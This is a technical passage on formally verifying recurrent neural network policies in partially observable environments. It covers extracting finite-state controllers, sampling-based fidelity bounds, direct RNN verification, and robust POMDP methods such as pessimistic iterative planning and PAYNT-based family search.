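If the controller never causes some event, the network may still cause it with positive probability, even if the two policies differ only slightly. Policy networks usually end in a softmax layer, which turns the actions' scores into positive probabilities, so a network that samples its actions can take any legal action after any history. If it can reach a state where some legal action causes a crash, its crash probability is above zero, even if the controller's is zero.

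The effect is worse in tasks that never end. In an LSTM, every component of the hidden state lies between −1 and 1, so the scores that a single linear layer computes from it are bounded, and no action's probability can fall below a positive floor. Suppose the floor is one in a million and a fatal action is available at every step. The network then crashes within 100 steps with probability at least about 0.0001, and in an endless run it crashes with probability one. A controller that never takes the fatal action never crashes, although its distance from the network may be only 0.000001 per step.

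Some extraction methods produce controllers that misleadingly rule out actions the network could take. Alergia estimates probabilities from counts, so any action missing from the recorded runs gets probability zero. The controllers of Carr and colleagues copy the probabilities from the softmax layer, so every action keeps a positive probability. If such a controller gives every legal action a positive probability and a model checker finds that it never crashes, then no sequence of legal actions leads to a crash in the model, and the result holds for the network only because it holds for every policy.

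An engineer can avoid the problem by removing the fatal actions before sampling, or by always taking the most probable action. Either change creates a new policy, which may perform differently from the original sampling policy.

A bound on the controller's expected cost may also fail for the network. The corridor controller takes 6 steps on average and satisfies a limit of 10. The faulty network's average is infinite, because with probability 0.069 it never finishes. If every run stops after at most 600 steps, its average is about 46. When no run can cost more than C, the two expected costs differ by at most C times the probability that the actions ever differ. Here that bound is 600 · 0.069 ≈ 41, and the actual difference is about 40. Without a maximum cost per run, the difference can be arbitrarily large even when the probability of disagreement is small.

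### What sampling can establish

If the network and the controller are both deterministic and never disagree in 3,000 independent complete runs, then with 95% confidence the probability that they disagree during a run is below about 0.001. The network's probability of meeting any specification is then within about 0.001 of the controller's. For the faulty corridor network, 43 runs are enough for a 95% chance of finding a disagreement.

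Policies that sample their actions need a different test, because two identical policies would often draw different actions. The engineer can run the controller and compute min(1, p/q) at each step, where p and q are the probabilities that the network and the controller gave to the action the controller took. The product of these values over a run, averaged over many runs, estimates the probability that the coupled policies never choose different actions during a run.

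For the corridor network that turns left with probability (1 + h)/2 and a controller that always turns correctly, this average is 6/7, the same as the overlap between their distributions over runs. The bound therefore shows that the network succeeds with probability at least 6/7, which is again its exact success probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 runs are enough to estimate this average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence.

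An engineer who can simulate the network can also estimate its success probability without a controller. If the network succeeds in all of 3,000 runs, its failure probability is below 0.001 with 95% confidence, the same limit that the comparison gives. Extraction therefore does not improve this estimate for a policy that nearly always succeeds.

Measuring how often the network and the controller disagree has a larger advantage over counting the network's successes when the success probability is further from 1. If the model checker gives the controller a value of exactly 0.97 and the policies agree throughout 3,000 runs, the network's value is within 0.001 of 0.97. Counting successes in the same runs would leave a margin of about 0.006, and reducing it to 0.001 would take about 112,000 runs. The comparison is more precise because the model checker has already averaged over the environment's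 randomness, leaving only the disagreements to estimate. This advantage disappears when the policies disagree in about one run in 200.

The comparison also covers every specification, so an engineer who later adds a requirement for complete runs can check it on the controller and subtract the same 0.001, without new simulations.

Sampling remains impractical for rare failures. If a specification allows a crash probability of one in a million, the engineer needs about three million runs without a disagreement between the controller and the network, the same number of crash-free runs that a direct test would need. Tasks that never end are even harder to check, because a test can never observe a complete run.

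Extraction can still help find rare failures, because a model checker computes the controller's success probability even from pairs that almost never occur. The engineer can construct a history that leads to a critical pair and feed it to the network. If the network fails there too, the error is real, whatever the controller's fidelity. This works only for faults that the extraction preserved. The engineer could find the failure in twelve-cell corridors using the 25-node controller that L* can learn from the faulty corridor network, but not using the two-node controller, which lacks the fault.

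### Running the controller or the quantized network

The simplest solution is to run the controller instead of the network. The 2020 version of the method outputs the extracted controller once it meets the specification, so Carr and colleagues use the network only to find a good controller. Hudák and colleagues also say that their ultimate aim is to find a controller. Fidelity to the network then matters only as a way to get good performance.

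This solution works well if the controller performs as well as the network, as it nearly did on Hudák and colleagues' single POMDPs. But the controller has entries only for the model's finite set of observations, while a network may respond sensibly to a camera image or sensor reading that the model doesn't include. An engineer who trained a network for that ability loses it by switching to the controller, although the guarantee never covered such observations.

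An engineer can also run the quantized network. If there are finitely many observations, querying this network gives a complete table that is an equivalent controller, so anything proved for the table holds for the quantized network. A proof for a table built from recorded runs does not necessarily hold for the quantized network, because the table has empty entries. A proof for the controller also does not cover a modified network whose LSTM keeps its unrounded memory, as Carr and colleagues' description suggests theirs does.

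There is little reason to keep the neural network running when a complete table exists, since a lookup is faster and gives the same answers. Rounding also makes the network sensitive to tiny numerical errors. If an encoder output lies almost exactly on a rounding threshold, a different processor may round it the other way and move the memory to another node. The quantized network would be useful for raw images, because no table can list them all, but without a complete table there is no proof.

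### Verifying the network directly

Researchers have also proved properties of recurrent networks without a controller. *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) shows how to verify agents with ReLU units by unrolling the recurrent network into one without recurrence. The procedure is sound and complete for requirements in a simplified version of LTL on runs of limited length, so it can prove or refute any such requirement.

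The calculation gets harder with every step. A ReLU unit behaves differently for positive and negative inputs, and solvers represent which case applies with a variable that is 0 or 1. This makes the problem a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A network with 64 ReLU units needs up to 64 of these variables per step, and each one can double the number of combinations.

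*Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) encodes the recurrent network directly in such a program and gives a sound algorithm for requirements without a time limit. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) adds a quick first pass that computes a range for every unit's input at every step. If the range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the unit needs no 0-or-1 variable at that step.

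They compared the three methods on a lunar lander controlled by a network with two recurrent layers of 32 units. The requirement was that the lander's tilt stay below a given angle at a given step. The table shows the range of times in seconds for three angles.

| Step | Akintunde and colleagues | Hosseini and Lomuscio | Hosseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 | 6–7 | 0.1 or less |
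| 5 | 7,972–8,649 | 78–84 | 50–56 |
| 6 | over 10,000 | 93–114 | 72–80 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392–2,241 | 396–553 |

The methods have become much faster, but ten steps is still far fewer than the several hundred in each run of Hudák and colleagues' experiments. They also need more computation as the network grows, while the computation needed to check a controller depends on its number of nodes, not on the size of the network it came from.

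Hosseini and colleagues prove that verifying requirements without a time limit is undecidable in general, but in some cases an inductive invariant gives a simple proof. An inductive invariant is a set of pairs of environment state and hidden state that contains every starting pair and that the system cannot leave. If no pair in the set violates the requirement, the system never violates it.

The faulty corridor network has such an invariant for the requirement that it never enter the trap. After the cue, h is positive in every state on the left side and negative on the right. Multiplying h by 0.9 never changes its sign, and the network either turns in the direction given by the sign or stands still. It therefore never enters the trap, however long the corridor is. This proof covers infinitely many hidden states and doesn't require extracting a controller.

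Finding the invariant automatically is harder. Hosseini and colleagues try two searches, and both would return "unknown" here. The first collects the pairs that the system can reach until no new pairs appear, which would never happen because h takes a new value in each corridor cell. The second starts from all conceivable pairs and follows them forward until none violates the requirement. It would fail because the trap is among those pairs and nothing that enters it ever leaves.

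In their experiments, a network had to balance a pole on a moving cart and keep both within given limits forever. The method proved this for a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units, in 5 to 12 seconds for each of the four angles tested. A network with a single layer of 16 units failed the requirement, which the method detected in two or three seconds. With a single layer of 32 units, the method ran out of time for two of the four angles. These results apply to an approximation of the cart's physics, because the method needs piecewise-linear equations and the true ones contain trigonometric functions.

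*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) looks for simpler invariants, such as an upper limit on a unit's value that grows in proportion to the number of steps. A solver chooses the growth rates one layer at a time, which is much easier than unrolling the whole network, and the method tightens the limits if they are too loose to prove the requirement. The method analyses a network on a given range of inputs and does not model an environment that reacts to the network's actions.

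The results of Hosseini and colleagues also differ in kind from those of a probabilistic model checker. Their environment is non-deterministic, so several next states may be possible but have no probabilities, and a requirement must hold on every possible path. Even the perfect corridor controller fails "eventually reach the goal", because it could stay in the corridor forever, although the probability of this is zero. These methods suit requirements such as "never enter the trap", but "reach the goal with probability at least 0.95" needs a different kind of analysis.

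### Estimating the share of unsafe hidden states

A more recent approach combines sampling with direct access to the network's memory. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, fix a state of the environment and ask what share of the hidden states that the network can have there lead to an undesired action. They prove that computing the exact share is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Their method, RNN-ProVe, estimates it:

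1. Record pairs of environment state and hidden state while the network trains.
2. Train a classifier to predict whether a given hidden state can occur in a given environment state.
3. Draw hidden vectors at random and keep those that the classifier accepts.
4. Run the network on the accepted vectors and count the undesired actions.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of samples needed. In the worked example, the total error may be at most 5% with 99.9% confidence. The classifier is wrong 1% of the time, and the remaining 4% is split evenly between the error in measuring that rate and the error in counting the undesired actions. Each estimate needs about 10,400 samples, which a graphics processor handles in a fraction of a second.

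The classifier matters because most random vectors never occur as hidden states in practice. In a 4 × 4 grid with obstacles, an exact method took 223 seconds to find that 1.44% of the possible hidden states led to a collision. RNN-ProVe estimated 1.42% in 0.03 seconds. Sampling random vectors without the classifier gave 23.87%. In a 16 × 16 grid, the exact method didn't finish within 45 minutes, while RNN-ProVe estimated 0.79% with an error margin of 2.61%, so the true rate could be zero or 3%.

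The margin may also be too small. The classifier for the 16 × 16 grid was wrong in 1.64% of cases and accepted only about one vector in eight. If its mistakes were all vectors it should have rejected, they could make up 13% of the accepted ones and so affect the estimated share by much more than 1.64%.

The share of unsafe hidden states can also differ from the probability that a run fails, because it counts all hidden states equally, however rarely they occur. In the corridor, the hidden state at the left junction can be 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and the network stands still if this value is at most 0.3. If the classifier accepted every value between 0 and 1, the method would report that 30% of the hidden states are unsafe. The network fails in only 6.9% of runs, because it seldom walks through a corridor long enough to produce such small values.

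A specification such as P≥0.95(♦ goal) concerns runs, so RNN-ProVe cannot check it, but an engineer can use its estimates to find where a network is sensitive to its history. In an 8 × 8 grid, for example, the average violation rate was about 13%, and the worst cells were near obstacles. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that very rare violations require very large samples, as with any sampling method.

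### Bounds from a learned model

Some training methods provide a bound of their own. *The Wasserstein Believer* (Avalos, Delgrange et al., 2023) trains a policy together with a latent model, a simplified POMDP with states learned from experience. A learned function, rather than an ordinary recurrent network, updates an approximate belief over the latent states, and the policy chooses actions based on that belief. The method needs access to the environment's true state only during training.

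They prove that the average difference between the policy's value in the real environment and in the latent model is at most a weighted sum of training losses. These losses measure the errors in the learned rewards, transitions, observations and belief updates. The policy's value is its expected reward, discounted by a factor γ per step.

The weights magnify small losses, just as a run of several hundred steps magnifies a small distance per step in the coupling bound. Suppose no reward is larger than 1, so the highest possible value is 1/(1 − γ). A transition loss L then adds up to γL/(1 − γ) of that maximum to the bound. With γ = 0.995, the factor that Hudák and colleagues used in training, a loss of 0.001 adds up to about 20%. The losses must therefore be extremely small for the bound to be useful.

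The theorem does not justify inferring that a guarantee for the controller holds for the network. It covers only policies that act on the learned beliefs, so an engineer can't apply it to an existing LSTM policy. It also concerns discounted rewards averaged over histories, while the specifications in this literature set a threshold for an undiscounted probability or cost from the start of a run. The beliefs are continuous even when the latent states are discrete, so a standard model checker can't analyse the policy in the latent model, just as it can't analyse an LSTM in the original one. Avalos and colleagues list formally verifiable policies as future work.

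## What the guarantee assumes about the environment model

If the extracted controller is run in place of the network, the guarantee no longer has to transfer from the controller to the network. But the guarantee is about a POMDP model, and it holds in the real environment only if the model has the right transition probabilities, its observation function matches the agent's sensor readings, and its finite set of states includes everything that affects what happens next.

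### A wrong number, a missing event, a missing state

So far the agent in the corridor has always read the sign correctly. Suppose its camera misreads the sign with probability 0.03. Each state in this model has exactly one observation, so a misreading needs its own state, and the camera's error rate becomes a transition probability. From a new starting state on the left side, the agent moves to "left sign, read correctly" with probability 0.97 and to "left sign, misread" with probability 0.03. The right side works the same way.

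The two-node controller turns in the direction it read from the sign. If the camera misreads the sign with probability 0.03, as the model assumes, the controller reaches the goal with probability 0.97, which meets the requirement of 0.95. If the true error rate is 0.06, it succeeds with probability 0.94 and violates the requirement. A model checker would still prove the requirement, because it uses only the model's error rate.

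The error rate is usually estimated from data. If an engineer tests the camera on 100 signs and counts three misreadings, the true rate could be as high as 7.6% at 95% confidence, which would reduce the controller's success probability to 0.924. With twelve misreadings in 400 tests, the upper limit falls to about 4.8%, which is just low enough.

A model can also omit an event. Suppose the real corridor has loose floorboards that give the agent a 0.01 chance of falling into the trap at every step. The controller then succeeds with probability 0.942. The coupling bound for two policies in one environment also applies to one policy in two environments if the per-step distance is measured between the transition distributions. Here it limits the loss in success probability to 0.06, and the actual loss is 0.058.

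The guarantee can be wrong even when every probability in the model is correct, because the model may be missing a state. Suppose a camera misreads 6% of signs, and a controller reads each sign three times and follows the majority. If the misreadings are independent, the majority is wrong with probability 3 · 0.06² · 0.94 + 0.06³ ≈ 0.01, so model checking gives a success probability of 0.99. But if the camera misreads 6% of signs because those signs are dirty, all three readings of a dirty sign are wrong, and the controller succeeds with probability 0.94. To capture this, the model needs a state that records whether the sign is dirty.

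An engineer can ask how wrong the model may be before the guarantee fails. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) look for the largest change in the observation model that a policy can tolerate, for example when a sensor degrades or its calibration drifts. For the two-node controller and a threshold of 0.95, the largest tolerable error rate is 0.05. The worst-case value can only fall as the permitted change grows, so a root-finding algorithm can locate the limit. In one version of the problem, the change may depend on the whole history, but for a finite-state controller, considering changes that depend only on the current memory node is enough, which makes the problem tractable.

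### Two kinds of model sets

An engineer who does not trust a single model can check the controller against a set of models, which the literature describes in two main ways.

A robust POMDP replaces transition probabilities with sets of probabilities, most often intervals. Choosing numbers from the intervals that sum to one for each state and action gives an ordinary POMDP. A controller's robust value is its value in the worst POMDP that can be chosen this way, and researchers often describe that choice as made by an opponent called nature. If the camera's error rate lies between 0.01 and 0.076, the robust value of the two-node controller is 0.924.

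A hidden-model POMDP is a finite family of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations but different transitions and rewards. One member is the true model, but the agent does not know which. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) introduced the term. Its motivation is that an optimal policy for one POMDP may perform poorly in a slightly different one. The robust value is the worst value over the members of the family. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2025) studies finite sets whose members may also have different observation models, which can arise when experts disagree about the model. It reduces the multi-environment problem to one in which an adversary chooses the agent's initial belief. In the corridor, this belief would cover both which side the goal is on and which expert is right.

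The same controller can meet the requirement under a family of models and fail it under intervals. Suppose a scratch on the lens makes the camera misread either left signs or right signs with probability 0.08, and signs of the other kind with probability 0.01. A family with one model for each case gives a success probability of 1 − ½ · (0.08 + 0.01) = 0.955 in both, so the controller meets the requirement. Intervals from 0.01 to 0.08 also allow both error probabilities to be 0.08, although the scratch cannot cause this. The robust value is then 0.92, and the controller fails. Letting the probabilities vary independently for each state and action, a property called rectangularity, makes the worst case easier to compute, but it discards what the engineer knows about how errors occur together.

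Neither description covers the loose floorboards automatically. The usual interval model keeps zero-probability transitions at zero and gives every other transition a lower bound above zero. If the engineer didn't think of the floorboards and left out the transition they cause, no interval can apply to it until it is added. A family covers the floorboards only if one of its members has them loose.

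### Training against the worst model

Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs*, use extraction to search for a controller with a good robust value. One round of their method works as follows:

1. Take one POMDP from the set and compute an approximately optimal policy for it, using a heuristic such as QMDP.
2. Simulate 256 runs of up to 200 steps each, and record the histories and the policy's actions.
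3. Train a recurrent network with 16 hidden units to imitate those actions.
4. Cluster the network's hidden states into at most nine memory nodes, and query the network to fill in the transition table.
5. Compute the controller's worst-case expected cost over the whole set.
6. Find a POMDP in the set that is particularly bad for this controller, and return to step 1 with it.

The teacher in step 1 sees only the belief, so its actions never depend on information missing from the history. Carr and colleagues instead let their teacher see the environment's state. A teacher that uses QMDP still undervalues gathering information, and would not lift the cloth from a covered sign to read it.

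Step 5 combines the controller with the robust POMDP into a robust Markov chain, whose transition probabilities are again sets. For a pair of environment state s and memory node n, the worst-case cost V satisfies

V(⟨s, n⟩) = C(⟨s, n⟩) + max_P Σ_⟨s′, n′⟩ P(⟨s′, n′⟩ | ⟨s, n⟩) · V(⟨s′, n′⟩)

where C is the expected cost of the next action and the maximum is over all transition probabilities that the intervals allow.

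This equation gives nature slightly too much freedom, because nature can choose different probabilities in the same environment state depending on the controller's memory node. Consider the controller whose memory slips to the other node with probability 0.01 in each corridor cell, and let the chance of arriving at the junction be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.3. If nature must fix one number per state, its worst choice is 0.1, and the success probability is 0.924. In the robust chain, nature can choose 0.1 while the memory is correct and 0.3 once it is wrong, so that the agent is more likely to reach the junction before the memory slips back. This lowers the success probability to 0.920. An engineer who requires 0.922 would reject the controller even though it meets the requirement in every POMDP with one fixed number per state. The computed guarantee is never better than the controller's true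 worst case, as Galesloot and colleagues prove for expected costs.

The POMDP for the next round cannot depend on the controller's memory, so step 6 uses a linear program to choose one distribution for each state and action. The program adds up the worst-case costs over all memory nodes with equal weight, including nodes the controller rarely visits. Its result is therefore only a heuristic for the worst model, but this affects only the training, because the guarantee comes from step 5.

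The loop is sound but incomplete, like that of Carr and colleagues. Galesloot and colleagues leave open whether their loop converges. They ran it for 50 rounds and kept the best controller. They also point out that when the extraction is poor, the robust value is a poor measure of the network's performance, and the POMDP chosen for the next round does not help the network improve.

### How much the pessimism helps

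Galesloot and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. In Aircraft, an agent must avoid a collision without knowing exactly how reliably the pilot responds or how often the other aircraft changes direction; both probabilities lie between 0.6 and 0.8. In the other three tasks, an agent moves around a grid with adversaries, and each move has a probability between 0.1 and 0.4 of taking the agent several cells instead of one.

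They compared their method with sequential convex programming (SCP), which optimizes the probabilities in a controller whose structure the user fixes in advance. The table shows worst-case expected costs, so lower is better. The second column gives the cost for an agent that can see the full state, and no controller in the POMDP can achieve a lower cost. The last column is the median over 20 random seeds.

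| Task | Full observability | SCP, 3 nodes | SCP, 9 nodes | Extracted, up to 9 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 94.24 | 116.03 | 116.58 | 103.91 |
| Avoid | 18.05 | 20.07 | 29.51 | 18.29 |
| Evade | 31.19 | 37.97 | 39.78 | 37.95 |
| Intercept | 16.99 | 31.57 | 101.12 | 47.82 |

On Avoid, the extracted controller is within 1.4% of the lower bound, so it has little room to improve. On Intercept, the three-node SCP controller does much better than the extracted one. Intercept requires the agent to gather information, and Galesloot and colleagues suggest that QMDP's weakness at this may explain the result. SCP does worse with nine nodes than with three on every task, although a nine-node controller can do anything a three-node one can. A likely reason is that the larger optimization problem has more poor local optima.

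To test whether choosing the worst model matters, they also ran the loop with four other choices: a fixed POMDP built from the lower ends of the intervals, a fixed one built from the upper ends, a single random one, and a new random one in every round. Pessimistic selection was clearly better on Aircraft and Intercept and about equal to the alternatives on Evade. On Avoid, the POMDP built from the upper ends gave slightly better controllers than pessimistic selection, while the other three alternatives did very badly.

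Results like those on Evade limit what a benchmark can show about robustness. Krale, Bovy and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating Policies for Robust POMDPs*, observe that in some robust POMDPs an agent can find an optimal policy by preparing for only a restricted class of opponents. A good score on such a benchmark does not show that a method can handle a fully adversarial nature. They constructed three benchmarks where preparing for a restricted class is not enough. They evaluate a policy by solving an equivalent Markov decision process in which only nature makes choices, since the agent's policy is fixed.

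### Searching a family with PAYNT

The robust version of Lexpop works with hidden-model POMDPs, which are families of POMDPs. Hudák and colleagues start with a buffer of POMDPs from the family, six chosen at random on most tasks. In each round they train the recurrent policy on the buffer with PPO, extract a controller, find the family member in which the controller performs worst, and add that member to the buffer. The loop stops after an hour.

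PAYNT, a tool built on the model checker Storm, searches for the worst member of a family. The largest family has 12,000 members, and checking a separate Markov chain for each in every round would be slow. PAYNT can instead merge many members into one model in which an adversary chooses, in each state, which member's transitions apply. In the scratched-lens family, the adversary picks the first camera for left signs and the second for right signs, which gives a success probability of 0.92. No member of the group can do worse, so if PAYNT has already found a member below 0.92 elsewhere, it can discard the whole group without checking its members individually. Otherwise it splits the group and repeats the analysis on the parts, which here gives 0.955 for both cameras. The final robust value is exact for the family, unlike the conservative bound for intervals.

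The simulator divides its 256 parallel environments unevenly among the models in the buffer. Each model gets 0.4 times as many as the next newer one, so with a long buffer the newest gets about 154, the second newest 61 and the third newest 25. The seventh newest model's share is less than one environment. Hudák and colleagues compare this to momentum, since the policy adapts mostly to the latest model while earlier ones still have some influence. The policy may therefore forget how to handle an old model, but PAYNT searches the whole family every time and can return that model to the buffer.

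### Results on seven families

The comparison method is RFPG, from *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*. It also uses PAYNT to find the worst-case environment, but it has no neural network. According to Robohub's *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments*, RFPG adjusts the controller's parameters directly, using gradients computed in the current worst-case environment. A heuristic sets the controller's size, up to four nodes.

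Each method had one hour per run and ten random seeds. The table gives the average robust value of the middle half of the runs. Higher values are better. The values for drone are success probabilities.

| Family | States | Members | RFPG | Lexpop, Alergia | Lexpop, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rover | 86 | 6,000 | 299.24 | 290.17 | 294.68 |
| obstacles-8-5 | 380 | 12,000 | −205.05 | −225.98 | −218.29 |
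| network | 4,000 | 140 | 3.51 | 3.76 | 3.78 |
| avoid | 13,000 | 1,600 | −174.23 | −161.01 | −163.15 |
| drone-2-6-1 | 44,000 | 3,200 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| avoid-large | 45,000 | 7,056 | −228.42 | −172.80 | −170.53 |
| moving_obstacles | 262,000 | 400 | −2,113.79 | −158.98 | −86.86 |

RFPG beats both versions of Lexpop by a statistically significant margin on rover and obstacles-8-5, the two families with the fewest states. It leads the surrogate by 1.5% on rover and about 6% on obstacles-8-5. Both are among the largest families by number of members, so the number of members matters less than the number of states. On avoid, only the Alergia version was significantly better than RFPG (p = 0.04), and RFPG produced the best single controller of all the runs.

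Each RFPG update computes a gradient through the complete state space, and on drone and moving_obstacles it could not finish a single update within the hour. Hudák and colleagues therefore restricted it to one memory node, which makes its controllers memoryless. The very large gaps on these two families show that RFPG does not scale to them, but not how good its controllers would be with more memory and time.

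The surrogate performed far better than Alergia on moving_obstacles. It keeps its weights between rounds, while Alergia learns a new controller from scratch each time. Hudák and colleagues found the surrogate's extraction more stable.

In another experiment, training used a randomly chosen member instead of searching for the worst one. On drone-2-6-1, training became unstable, and with every extraction method the extracted controllers had a much lower robust value than the network's simulated performance suggested. A random choice rarely picks a member on which the policy does badly, so the policy can do well on the models it has trained on and badly on a few of the other 3,200. The simulations would not reveal this, because they use only the models in the buffer.

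### The growing gap on avoid-large

In the single-POMDP experiments, the surrogate's value was at most 5% below the network's. The loss can be larger for families of POMDPs. Hudák and colleagues found a substantial gap on moving_obstacles, and on avoid-large the gap grew as the network improved. A robust policy may have to store evidence about which member of the family it is in, as well as information about the environment's state, so its hidden states can be harder to compress.

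Part of such a gap can come from how the two are compared. The network's value is an average from simulations on the buffer's POMDPs, while the controller's is its exact worst case over the whole family, so a controller identical to the network would still score lower. To help separate this effect from other causes of the gap, Hudák and colleagues also simulated the extracted controllers on the buffer's POMDPs.

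Avoid-large is also the benchmark on which the surrogate with continuous memory matched the original network. For that test, Hudák and colleagues removed the Gumbel-softmax layers and let the recurrent layer pass its hidden state directly to the next step. Because this surrogate matched the network, the recorded runs contained enough information to imitate it, so Hudák and colleagues blame the memory limit.

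The limit on avoid-large was ten nodes, and the controllers used 8.8 on average, which fits this explanation. But the change removed both the node limit and the difficulty of training through an approximately discrete memory. Ten nodes might be too few for any controller to match the network, or they might be enough and training might fail to find a controller that does. Repeating the extraction with limits of 20 and 50 nodes would help distinguish these cases, but the check in every round would take longer.
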